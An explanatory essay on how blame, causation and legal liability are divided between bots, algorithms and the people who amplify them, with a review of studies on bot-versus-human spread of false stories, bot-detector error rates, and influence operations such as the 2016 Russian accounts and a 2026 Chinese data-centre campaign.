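# Dividing responsibility between automated systems and the people who amplify them

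## What does it mean to blame a machine or a person for the same harm?

Many harms now result from software and people acting together. A program posts a false story and people pass it on. A trading program sells, and traders who see the price drop sell too. A cloned voice asks for an urgent payment and an employee sends the money. Investigators, courts and researchers then have to work out how much of the harm to attribute to the software, to the people who built and ran it, and to those whose own choices increased the harm. They draw on tort and criminal law, the philosophy of responsibility, and statistical methods for estimating what would otherwise have happened. They often disagree, partly because nobody can replay the events without the software, and partly because people use the word "responsible" for several different things.

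The automated component is the software in the chain of events that leads to a harm. It may be a bot (an account run wholly or mostly by software), a trading algorithm, a recommender system that chooses what each user sees in their feed, a generative model that produces text, images or sound, or an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A human amplifier is a person whose choice enlarges what an automated component began, by sharing it, reporting it, trading on it or paying.

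### A rumour about a bank

In an invented case, a small marketing company runs a website that looks like a local newspaper and fills it with text from a generative model. One night the model produces a false story that a regional bank has stopped paying out savings, and the company publishes it without anyone reading it. A separate operator, who earns money from clicks, runs six hundred bots that repost anything alarming about banks, and by dawn they have reposted the story forty thousand times. A night-shift moderator at the social network receives an alert about it, along with several hundred others, and dismisses the alert in a few seconds. At eight o'clock a well-known television presenter shares the story with two million followers and adds, "Is this true?" By noon there are queues at the branches. The bank shuts for two days, and some local firms cannot pay that week's wages.

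Asking who did it can be a question about causal contribution, moral responsibility or legal liability. Causal contribution is how much a party's presence changed the outcome, whatever the party intended. Moral responsibility depends on whether it is fair to blame the party, given what it knew, what it intended and what it could have done. Legal liability is the duty to pay or undergo punishment that a court or regulator imposes, and it may not exactly match either of the others.

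The savers in the queue show that people can help cause a harm without being blamed or held liable for it. Their withdrawals closed the bank, and if they had stayed at home, the story would have remained a silly item on an obscure site. They therefore contributed as much to the harm as anyone. Yet few people would blame a saver who saw the queue and joined it, and it is hard to imagine a court making her compensate the bank.

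Philosophers usually distinguish causing a harm from being to blame for it by two conditions, control and knowledge. In an example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a guest walking down a hall knocks over the host's Ming vase. If a child ran into the guest from behind, the guest had no control over the fall. If someone had just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opened, the guest could not have known it was there. In both cases the guest is part of the cause but is not to blame.

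The six hundred bots can never meet either condition. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, hold that an AI system is never a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. They note that other writers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness, sentience or understanding. Blame therefore has to go to people or institutions, and the obvious candidate is the operator, who chose what the bots would repost and could have foreseen that some of it would be false.

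The presenter is a harder case. Nobody forced her to share the story, so she had control, and the dispute would be about what she ought to have known. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* separates being answerable from being to blame. A driver who dents a parked car owes its owner an explanation straight away, although the explanation (a small boy ran into the road) may clear him. The presenter is answerable in the same way. Some people will excuse her if she rang the bank first and got no reply, but most will not if she shared the story because it would draw attention. Porter and colleagues add that a person deserves resentment or punishment only if they also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care towards others.

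### Where the law parts company with blame

AI systems have no legal personality in England and Wales, according to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), so nobody can sue or prosecute them and claimants must find a person or a company instead. The candidates may include whoever trained the model, supplied the data, adapted the model for a particular use, built it into a product, sold the product or used it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives it as one reason why computing makes blame hard to assign, since each contribution may have been harmless without the rest.

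Liability can be narrower than blame. Criminal offences usually require a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, and a company that uses an AI system may lack the relevant knowledge. The Law Commission imagines a firm whose AI system sends investors messages that no human reads, and makes false statements because it has learned that they win more agreements. It is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but the firm's staff did not know of any particular falsehood, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that they took an unreasonable risk. The marketing company in the bank story could offer a similar defence to a charge of dishonesty, but that defence may not help against a claim of carelessness. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on non-deliberate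 AI harms. According to the summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a company is more likely to be liable for AI-generated statements if it adopts them as its own or publishes them without adequate oversight.

Liability can also be wider than blame. An employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed, however careful the employer was. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and *What's my role?* (2024) describes it as responsibility that can exist without any causal contribution. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the employee must still have caused the harm for which the employer is liable. Some criminal offences need no fault at all. In one English example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, a person commits an offence by letting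 polluting matter into controlled water even if he could not reasonably have known that he was doing so.

### Amplification in both directions

In the bank story, people amplify what software started, but many cases happen in the reverse order. For example, a fund manager decides to sell a large holding, and an execution algorithm splits the sale into thousands of smaller ones and sends them out faster than buyers arrive. Or a man posts an angry rumour about a neighbour, expecting forty friends to read it, and a recommender system shows it to a million strangers.

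In these cases the software extends a person's reach, often to people and places they never had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing adds that technology shapes what people do without determining it. The fund manager could have set a slower pace, and somebody at the platform decided what the recommender system should favour.

Most real chains contain both kinds of amplification, one after the other, so it matters where an account begins. If the bank story starts at the website, it is about a machine that misled people. If it starts at the presenter's post, it is about a celebrity who caused a panic, with the social network's software spreading her message. If it starts on the day the operator wrote the bots' instructions, it looks like a human scheme with some automated help. None of these versions contains a false statement, but each leaves out different causes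 and so cannot give them any weight.

### The but-for test

To find out whether something made a difference, we have to compare what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if that one thing had been different. Courts do this with the but-for test, which counts something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a visitor leaves a garden gate open, and the dog gets out and digs up a flower bed across the road. If the gate had been shut, the dog would have stayed in the garden, so the open gate was a cause of the damage.

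If two cooks, unaware of each other, each put enough salt in the same pot of soup to ruin it, the soup would still have been inedible had either one left it alone. Neither cook therefore passes the but-for test, even though nobody else touched the soup. This is called overdetermination, where a harm has several causes and each is sufficient alone. The standard legal example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Courts reject the conclusion that neither fire was a cause.

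Bot networks raise the same difficulty. If two rival networks were pushing the bank story equally hard that night, each operator can say, perhaps truthfully, that the presenter would have seen it anyway.

One remedy is to count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. If two cooks each add enough salt to ruin a pot of soup, the first cook's salt and the soup are sufficient without the second cook's salt. The first cook's salt is a necessary part of that set, so the first cook is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Porter and colleagues use this test for AI incidents, but only to decide whether a party was a cause, not which cause mattered most. Expressing the contributions as percentages requires other tools.

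If one fire burns a house down and a second reaches the site ten minutes later, only the first caused the loss, even though the second would have destroyed the house anyway. Courts handle such cases by asking whether the act made the harm happen sooner than it otherwise would have.

The but-for test can also count too many people as causes. The company that hosts the marketing firm's website passes it, and so does whoever sold the presenter her phone. Lawyers therefore add a second filter, usually called legal or proximate cause, which excludes causes that are too remote and harms that nobody could have foreseen. A later human choice may also break the chain of causation. In the Anglo-American doctrine that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation sets out, the later person must act freely, independently of the first wrongdoer, and with serious fault, which usually means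 intentionally. So if the presenter shared the story carelessly, her post would not by itself relieve the bots' operator of responsibility. If someone knew the story was false and spread it to ruin the bank, that might well relieve the operator.

Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI developers to knife manufacturers, who are not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. A developer is likewise unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Where the AI acts autonomously and no criminal is involved, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for the harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

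All of this assumes that someone can say what would have happened otherwise, and often nobody can. If a man destroys the life preserver on a tugboat and a sailor later falls overboard and drowns, we may not know whether anyone would have thought to throw it, or thrown it far enough. The alternative can also be ambiguous. "Without the bots" might describe a night on which nobody reposted the story, or one on which other accounts picked it up a little later, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Opaque AI systems make the problem harder, because a claimant may be unable to show why the system produced what it did, or what it would have produced had the developer taken more care.

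### Five attribution errors

An attribution error assigns a party more or less causal responsibility or blame than the evidence supports. Five kinds occur in chains of software and people.

Causal contribution depends on an action's effects, not the effort behind it. If most of a campaign's forty thousand reposts reached only other bots, they changed very little, while the presenter's single post took her a few seconds and may have brought crowds into the streets. The number of accounts, the money spent and the skill of the deception reflect what someone put into a campaign. They may show a good deal about intent, and so about blame, but they don't measure how much the campaign contributed to the harm.

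Another error is to blame the first cause for everything, since a cause doesn't deserve more weight just because it came first. The false story was necessary to all that followed, but the presenter's post may have been just as necessary, and so was the queue. The story's necessity is therefore not enough reason to hold the company that published it responsible for the whole loss.

Porter and colleagues warn that the person at the end of a long chain often carries the blame for decisions that others took much earlier. In the bank story, that person is the moderator. It is tempting to blame him because he was the last person in a position to stop the story before the presenter saw it, and his click is in the records. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, his blame depends on whether he could practically have acted differently with hundreds of alerts in the queue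 and a few seconds for each, whether he understood what he was looking at, and whether the task was reasonable in the first place. These are matters of degree, so he may still deserve some of the blame.

People also treat software as if it had no owner. "The algorithm did it" describes a cause but leaves out the people who chose to build, buy or switch on the algorithm. California has legislated against one form of this. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that it "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) announced the signing of the bill that became this section. Defendants may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the rule does not settle who caused the harm.

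Someone can be responsible for a machine without being at fault for the harm it causes. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant even though its makers tested it rigorously and met every applicable standard. Some injury of that sort was foreseeable because the robot and the child share a floor, but if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they may not have breached any duty, in which case a negligence claim would fail. The Commission does not assume that this is a defect in the law, because many harms that people cause without software also leave nobody liable.

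The last error is to attribute people's actions to software. The headline "AI causes run on bank" leaves out the presenter, who chose to share the story, and the savers, who chose to withdraw their money. Treating software as ownerless hides the people behind it, whereas this error hides the people who acted on its output, and a single sentence can contain both errors.

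## Do bots or people spread most false stories?

People post most of the false stories that researchers have counted on social media. Researchers dispute how large the bots' share is and how much of the human sharing would have happened without bots. Almost all the evidence comes from Twitter (renamed X in 2023), which for years gave outsiders free access to its public posts.

### Two studies that seem to contradict each other

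Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues made an influential case against bots in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017; published in a journal in 2018). They collected every public tweet from May 2016 to March 2017 that linked to an article on any of 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations considered unreliable. This gave them about 14 million tweets and nearly 400,000 articles. They checked only two samples of fifty articles, and could verify fewer than 15% of the articles in each.

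The researchers drew 1,000 of the accounts at random and ran the 915 they could still inspect through Botometer, a program that scores how much an account resembles known bots. Of these, 54 (6%) scored above the cut-off of 0.5. Those 54 had posted 3,587 of the sample's 11,656 tweets (31%), or about 66 each, compared with about 9 each for the other accounts. Among the accounts that posted the most links, 33% scored above the cut-off.

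Accounts that were likely bots were also especially common among those that shared a viral article in the first few seconds after it appeared on Twitter. Shao and colleagues conjecture that these early posts showed the article to enough people to start it spreading. Another possible explanation is that an account programmed to post every new link from a website will always be among the first to share it, whether or not anybody reads the article.

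In March 2018, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *The spread of true and false news online*. They traced how stories investigated by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, in about 126,000 cascades (chains of reshares that each start from one post) involving some 3 million people. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity, verification and time on Twitter.

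Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether bots explained why false stories spread faster than true ones. They compared the spread of both with and without the accounts that a bot detector had flagged. The bots sped up true and false stories by roughly the same amount, and false stories still spread faster when the bots were removed. The researchers concluded that the difference arises because people are more likely to share false news. Novelty may be part of the reason, since the false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, but the researchers do not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

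Both findings can be right, because Shao and colleagues measured who posted the links, while Vosoughi and colleagues measured why false stories did better than true ones. Suppose that without bots, a false story gets 1,700 shares and a true one gets 1,000. If bots then add 45% to each, the totals become 2,465 and 1,450. Bots account for 31% of the sharing, as in the first study, and the false story still gets 1.7 times as many shares as the true one, as in the second. The bots widen the false story's lead from 700 shares to 1,015, but they don't explain why it had a lead.

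The two groups also studied different material. Most of the articles in the first study came from obscure sites and were never examined by fact-checkers, whereas fact-checkers had examined every story in the second study's main data. Shao and colleagues note this difference and add that Vosoughi and colleagues ignored bots that reshare links first posted by people. That objection is hard to reconcile with the published paper by Vosoughi and colleagues, which describes removing all detected bots and, as a separate check, all cascades that bots had started.

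Neither study measured how much bots caused false stories to spread, and the 31% is a share of posting, which reflects the bots' activity more than their effect. Shao and colleagues do offer some evidence about the effect. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots about as often as they retweeted other people. Articles with more bot tweets also had disproportionately more human tweets, which Shao and colleagues read as a sign of amplification, but the same pattern would appear if bot operators chose articles that were going to do well anyway. Shao and colleagues also simulated removing accounts from the network, though that evidence has its own problems. Neither study shows whether anybody changed their mind.

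### How a bot detector works, and how it fails

Both studies used Botometer. Vosoughi and colleagues used it under its earlier name, BotOrNot, along with a second detector. Botometer's makers trained it on tens of thousands of accounts already labelled as bot or human. It analyses more than a thousand features of an account, including its followers, the timing of its posts, its language and the accounts it interacts with, and gives a score between 0 and 1. The score measures how closely the account resembles a bot, so researchers who want to count bots have to choose a cut-off.

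Bot detection depends on accurate labels. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data came from a collection of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, and that the researchers who collected the accounts never claimed they were automated.

Botometer's makers reported an area under the curve of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen bot had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person. Guesswork would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer daily for three months on 4,134 accounts that were mostly easy to classify, such as national politicians and openly labelled bots. They got 0.85 overall, and only 0.76 when they compared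 German politicians with German-language bots.

Even a good detector can miscount bots when they are rare. If 5% of 100,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag 4,000 bots and 4,750 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| People | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |

The detector flags 8,750 accounts, and only 4,000 of them (46%) are bots. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 8.75% of the accounts were bots, when the true share is 5%.

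In general, if a fraction p of accounts are bots, and the detector catches a fraction s of the bots and wrongly flags a fraction f of the people, then the share of flagged accounts that are bots is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). With the same detector, about 74% of the flags would be correct if 15% of accounts were bots, but only about 14% would be correct if 1% were. So the reliability of a flag depends on how common bots are, which is what most of these studies try to measure. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular reasoning, and add that a researcher can obtain almost any percentage of bots by moving the cut-off.

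Researchers who know s and f can avoid this circularity by calculating the true share from the flagged share. In the example, it is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), which again gives 5%. But s and f have to be right for the accounts under study, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results suggest that both vary a lot between groups. *Social Bots* (2023), a practical guide, therefore recommends labelling a batch of accounts by hand in the setting being studied. It also warns against a fixed cut-off, since some accounts mix automatic and manual posting.

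A small change in Botometer's error rate could greatly change how many of the 54 accounts flagged in Shao and colleagues' sample were really bots. If Botometer caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 1% of people, about 45 of the 54 would be bots. If it wrongly flagged 5% of people, only about 9 would be. Both error rates are hypothetical, but either could produce the 6% they reported.

Gallwitz and Kreil tried to find out how often Botometer's flags are wrong. They repeated a German study by Keller and Klinger, who had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of the main political parties were bots. About 20 months later, Botometer flagged 51.8% of the followers at the same cut-off. Gallwitz and Kreil then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, chosen at regular intervals down the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only one tweet. They also checked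 121 accounts that Dunn and colleagues had counted as bots in the American vaccine debate. Of these, 116 showed no sign of automation, and the other five were harmless, such as a feed of job advertisements.

Their conclusion that this whole field of research has studied false alarms goes further than their evidence. They could not inspect accounts that had been deleted, and a person reading tweets may fail to recognise a well-made bot. The followers of a German party are also a different population from the accounts that posted the most links to unreliable American websites. The checks do show that a count of flagged accounts is not a reliable count of bots unless someone verifies the flags.

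#### If the busiest people are the ones flagged

Detection errors can distort the bots' share of posts more than their share of accounts. Suppose that in the same group of 100,000, each bot posts 20 false stories, 4,750 very active people also post 20 each, and the other 90,250 people post 2 each. The bots' true share of the posts is 27%. If the detector wrongly flags people at random, the measured share is about 25%. If the 4,750 people it wrongly flags are the very active ones, the measured share is 47%, because their posts are counted as bot posts.

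Shao and colleagues anticipated this problem. In a separate sample of 11,190 Twitter accounts, they found no correlation between how much an account posted and its bot score. That supports their method, but the sample covered Twitter accounts in general, and the error rate may differ among people who post political links all day. Gallwitz and Kreil describe a study of the mask-wearing debate in which He and colleagues checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 of those accounts, and He and colleagues thought many of the flagged users were just "hyper-active tweeters".

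Detection errors affect Vosoughi and colleagues' result differently, because any bots the detector missed stayed in the data and counted as people. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer classed 61% of the bots in one public collection as human, so the number missed could be large. Vosoughi and colleagues' conclusion held when they repeated the analysis with a second detector and different cut-offs, but a bot that fooled both detectors would still be counted as a person.

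### People who share on an industrial scale

A small number of people can post as much as researchers once took as a sign of automation. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched American voter records to Twitter accounts and followed 664,391 registered voters from August to November 2020. Just 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. These supersharers were 58 years old on average, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans.

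About 5% of the voters in the panel followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news that reached their average follower. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked for automation in three ways. Botometer scores combined with manual checks suggested that at most 7.1% of the supersharers were bots. Their posting times resembled other people's, and they were no more likely to use apps that support automation. They differed in how much they retweeted, with retweets making up three-quarters of their tweets. The researchers cannot rule out more sophisticated automation, but they think the simplest explanation is that these people retweeted by hand.

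A supersharer is a person who amplifies fake news very persistently. But the figures don't show how much of the fake news on Twitter came from bots. The panel includes only accounts with the name and location of a registered voter, so a bot with an invented identity would rarely be included. The panel shows how unequally real people share fake news, but not how much other accounts share.

Somebody also has to write or publish what the supersharers pass on. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) found that the accounts behind a disproportionate amount of unreliable content included pundits with large followings, unreliable media outlets, people who work with those outlets, and influencers. Verified accounts, which then mostly belonged to public figures and organisations, had a similar role in the debate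 about COVID-19 vaccines. They were fewer than 6% of the accounts that posted links to unreliable sources on the subject but received about 34% of the retweets, according to *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*.

Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026) compared people and bots directly in *Unmasking Superspreaders*. They started from users who had posted the hashtags #coronahoax or #virushoax in early 2020, used a language model to identify tweets that endorsed conspiracy theories, and traced retweets back to 7,043 original authors. They ranked these authors by h-index, a measure of scientists' influence. An author has an h-index of 10 if ten of their tweets have each been retweeted at least ten times, so a single viral tweet counts for little. The top seven people, 0.1% of the authors, accounted for 12.35% of the conspiracy tweets in the data.

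Botometer flagged 918 of the authors (13%) as bots, and Kramer and colleagues attribute 35,109 conspiracy tweets to them. If that count has the same base as the figure for the seven people, 261,371 retweets, the flagged accounts produced about 13% of the total, only slightly more than the seven people did. The flagged accounts' share of the tweets would also nearly match their share of the authors, in contrast to the 6% of accounts that posted 31% of the links.

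The comparison has limits. Kramer and colleagues scored accounts whose tweets others had retweeted, so the 918 would not include bots that only retweet, which is much of what people fear bots do. Their low cut-off of 0.4 tends to flag more people as bots by mistake. They acknowledge that Twitter had removed many conspiracy accounts before they collected the data. If Twitter removed bots more readily than it removed well-known people, the bots' true share would be larger.

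### What happened after Twitter acted against false stories

Another way to find out how much human sharing depends on bots is to see what people do when the bots disappear. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026) come close to doing this in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination by Bots*. They started with 81 cancer claims that fact-checkers had found untrue, such as that marijuana cures cancer. They collected American tweets about these claims from 2011 to 2021 and trained a classifier to keep those supporting the claims, which left about 181,000 tweets from 96,836 accounts. Botometer could score about two-thirds of the accounts.

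Twitter began removing malicious accounts in 2017, reducing the visibility of suspicious accounts and misleading content in 2018, and adding labels and other information to misleading posts in 2020. Karami and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which models monthly figures and tests whether their level jumps when a measure begins. The number of bots spreading the false claims fell by an estimated 84% after removal began, 87% after the reduction in visibility and 72% after labelling. The volume of the bots' posts fell by 98% after removal began and 86% after the reduction in visibility, but did not change significantly after labelling. The number of people spreading the claims and the volume of their posts did not change significantly after any of the three measures.

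If this is right, it counts against the idea that bots were driving human sharing, because people kept sharing much as before after most of the bots had gone. But the study design supports this conclusion only weakly.

Karami and colleagues did not compare Twitter with a platform that took no action, or cancer claims with a topic the measures did not cover, so anything else that changed around the same dates could have caused the falls. They checked Google searches for "cancer" and found them stable over the decade. A change in public interest is therefore a less likely explanation, but there could still have been a general decline in the kind of account that Botometer flags.

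The classification of accounts is a more serious problem. Karami and colleagues classed an average of 48.5% of the accounts as bots across their cut-offs, roughly eight times the rate in Shao and colleagues' sample, so many of these "bots" were probably people. They also appear to have scored the accounts after the study period ended, since a third of the accounts were by then suspended, deleted, private or empty. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer often flags accounts that have been inactive for months or years. Someone who tweeted about a miracle cure in 2013 and then stopped using Twitter could therefore count as a bot, while someone who did the same in 2021 would not. This alone could make the number of bots appear to fall over time.

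The measures may also have affected people, even though the change among them was not significant. The published estimate and its standard error are compatible with anything from a halving to an almost sixfold rise in the number of people sharing false claims after removal began, so the study could easily have missed a substantial fall. Karami and colleagues found a large drop in accounts that Botometer classed as bots, but could not detect a drop in the rest.

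### Since language models began to write the posts

No comparable estimate of the split between bots and people seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. The two studies from 2026 use data from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kramer and colleagues' tweets date from 2020, and Karami and colleagues' from 2021 at the latest. X has since ended free access to its data and restricted how researchers may use it. It has also dropped its measures against COVID-19 misinformation and begun charging new accounts in some regions a small fee to deter bots. Any of these changes could have altered the balance in either direction. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues warn that changes in who uses the platform may also have altered who the supersharers are.

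Language models also remove some of the clues that detectors use. Botometer's features include an account's vocabulary, grammar and the emotions in its posts, and a bot that writes fluent, varied text will look more human on all three. The timing of its posts and its network of contacts may still reveal that it is a bot. Karami and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how well current tools detect such bots.

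They also describe bots that run on language models as still rare on Twitter, and say that some can be identified because they post phrases such as "as an AI language model" by mistake. That method finds only bots whose operators don't check what they publish, so a count based on it would leave out the rest. It can also catch the wrong accounts, since a person who pastes a chatbot's reply into a tweet without reading it could post the same phrase. It is becoming harder to tell from a post's text whether software runs the account. Checking a sample of accounts by hand would still help, but it requires each account's history and contacts, which have become harder to get.

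## When have bots been blamed for opinions people already held?

Since 2016, politicians, journalists and ordinary users have often blamed opinions they dislike on fake accounts, usually Russian or Chinese ones. Even an accurate count of bots would not show whether they had changed anyone's mind. Researchers have looked closely at a few of these claims and found little sign that the accounts persuaded people who didn't already agree with them.

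### The Russian accounts of 2016

During the 2016 American presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that appeared to belong to Americans. Investigators and researchers broadly agree that it wanted to deepen political divisions and help Donald Trump, partly by discouraging disaffected left-wing voters from backing Hillary Clinton. Many people called the accounts "Russian bots", although a good number were trolls, people posting under false identities.

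Facebook told the US Senate that 126 million of its users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content over two years. Twitter counted 288 million views in two and a half months. Some Americans came to doubt that Trump had won legitimately, but neither number measures whether anyone voted differently.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for such a change. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users, all of whom agreed to share their account details, three times between April and late October 2016. It asked them after the election how they had voted. Eady and colleagues collected all of the roughly 1.2 billion posts sent in the eight months before the election by the accounts these users followed, and identified the ones from accounts that Twitter had linked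 to the agency.

An estimated 63% of American Twitter users, about 32 million people, had at least one Russian post in their feed. But 1% of the respondents, about fifteen people, received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts, and the average was about 4 a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

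Self-described strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts went mainly to people who probably favoured Trump already. Few of the posts reached people because they followed a Russian account. By election day, 75% to 80% of the exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users.

Eady and colleagues compared each respondent's answers in April with the same person's answers in October. The questions covered eight policy issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, as well as general ideology and how far apart the respondent thought the two candidates were. This removes differences between people that stay constant, such as a lifelong attachment to one party. Respondents with more Russian posts in their feeds had not moved towards Trump's positions, and they did not see the candidates as further apart.

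Failing to find a relationship doesn't show that there is none, so Eady and colleagues used equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude effects larger than a chosen size. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could exclude a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is fairly loose. The large field experiments on political advertising that they cite found effects of about 0.01, so the study could easily have missed a shift in attitudes as small as an advertisement produces.

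They also simulated how respondents would have voted had nobody seen any Russian posts. The median estimate was that Trump lost 0.18 percentage points because of the posts, and 90% of the simulations fell between a loss of 1.15 points and a gain of 0.78. These estimates apply to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If a gain of 0.78 points among them came entirely from voters switching from Clinton to Trump, each switch would change the margin by two votes. The margin across the whole electorate would then move by about 0.78 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.33 points, assuming Twitter users vote as often as other people. That is less than half of the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, although the effect in a single state could have differed from the national average.

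Eady and colleagues stress that their estimates may not be causal, because nobody assigned the posts at random. People choose whom to follow, and a change in someone's politics over the summer could affect both their feed and their vote. The researchers knew which posts entered a feed but not which ones the person read. They relied on Twitter's own list of Russian accounts and did not study Facebook or that year's hacking operations. Because the heavily exposed respondents were mostly committed Republicans, the results provide little evidence about how undecided voters would have reacted to the same number of posts.

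### Two hundred accounts or two hundred thousand

By 2026 many Americans objected to the data centres that AI companies were building, because they worried about electricity prices, strain on the grid and water use. That June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned, one of which it named "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators seemed to belong to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising household bills, and probably fake accounts posted these on X next to links to genuine news stories.

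OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, told CyberScoop that the debate already existed and that he saw no signs the interference had succeeded (*OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation*, 2026).

On 27 August, X announced that its safety team had found a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts. It said posts from 200 of them could "manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI and energy policy. X did not name those 200 accounts, or disclose how many people had responded to them or what the other accounts had been doing.

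The next day the conservative site Townhall published an article by Bolt (2026), *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda*. The headline applied to the whole farm a claim that X had made about one account in a thousand. Other outlets were more careful, and the full headline of TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) added that many Americans already shared those fears. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that politicians were already describing the 200 accounts as 200,000 that had manufactured the opposition. That would mean any American who objected to a data centre was either a bot or had been fooled by bots.

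*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, who co-directs a disinformation research centre at Clemson University, looked for the bots' posts. He searched Clemson's data on suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag that appeared in the screenshots in X's announcement. (In a capacity auction, a grid operator pays power suppliers to guarantee supply for a later year.) OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so the two companies were probably describing parts of the same network. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. X had suspended the accounts after a few posts each, and at least 59 of the posts had received no likes, replies or reposts.

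Many of the posts linked to local news about an auction that had cleared at the maximum price allowed, so readers could have learned the same thing from their newspaper. Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said no real humans had seen the posts. That claim goes slightly beyond his evidence, because people can read a post without responding to it, and a search for one hashtag would miss any of the 200 accounts that never used it. Still, new accounts with almost no followers reach very few people. The posts he found had also stopped seven months before X's announcement, while the public argument went on.

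Under the but-for test, these accounts almost certainly did not cause Americans to oppose data centres, since the opposition already existed when the operators joined in.

OpenAI and X would both benefit if the public believed that opposition to data centres came from China. OpenAI needs data centres and has raised money to build them, and X belongs to Elon Musk, whose companies also build them. This makes OpenAI's main finding, that the campaign failed, more believable, because it was the less convenient conclusion for the company. X's announcement is harder to assess. DiResta points out that Twitter used to give outside researchers the posts it had removed, so that people with no stake in the subject could check what the accounts had done and whether anyone had noticed.

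### Rating how far a campaign travels

OpenAI rated the two campaigns on the scale from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Nimmo designed it so that researchers could compare influence operations as soon as they found them, using evidence that others could check. Researchers rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve, so the scale rates how far its content has spread.

| Category | How far the content has travelled |
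|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Prominent people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

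Suppose the invented story about the failing bank had come from an influence operation. While the bots were reposting it to people who already followed alarming news about banks, it would have been in Category One. Spreading to football fans and parents' groups on the same network would have moved it to Category Two. The television presenter's post would have taken it straight to Category Five, and the queues outside the branches to Category Six. A single person can therefore cause an operation to skip categories.

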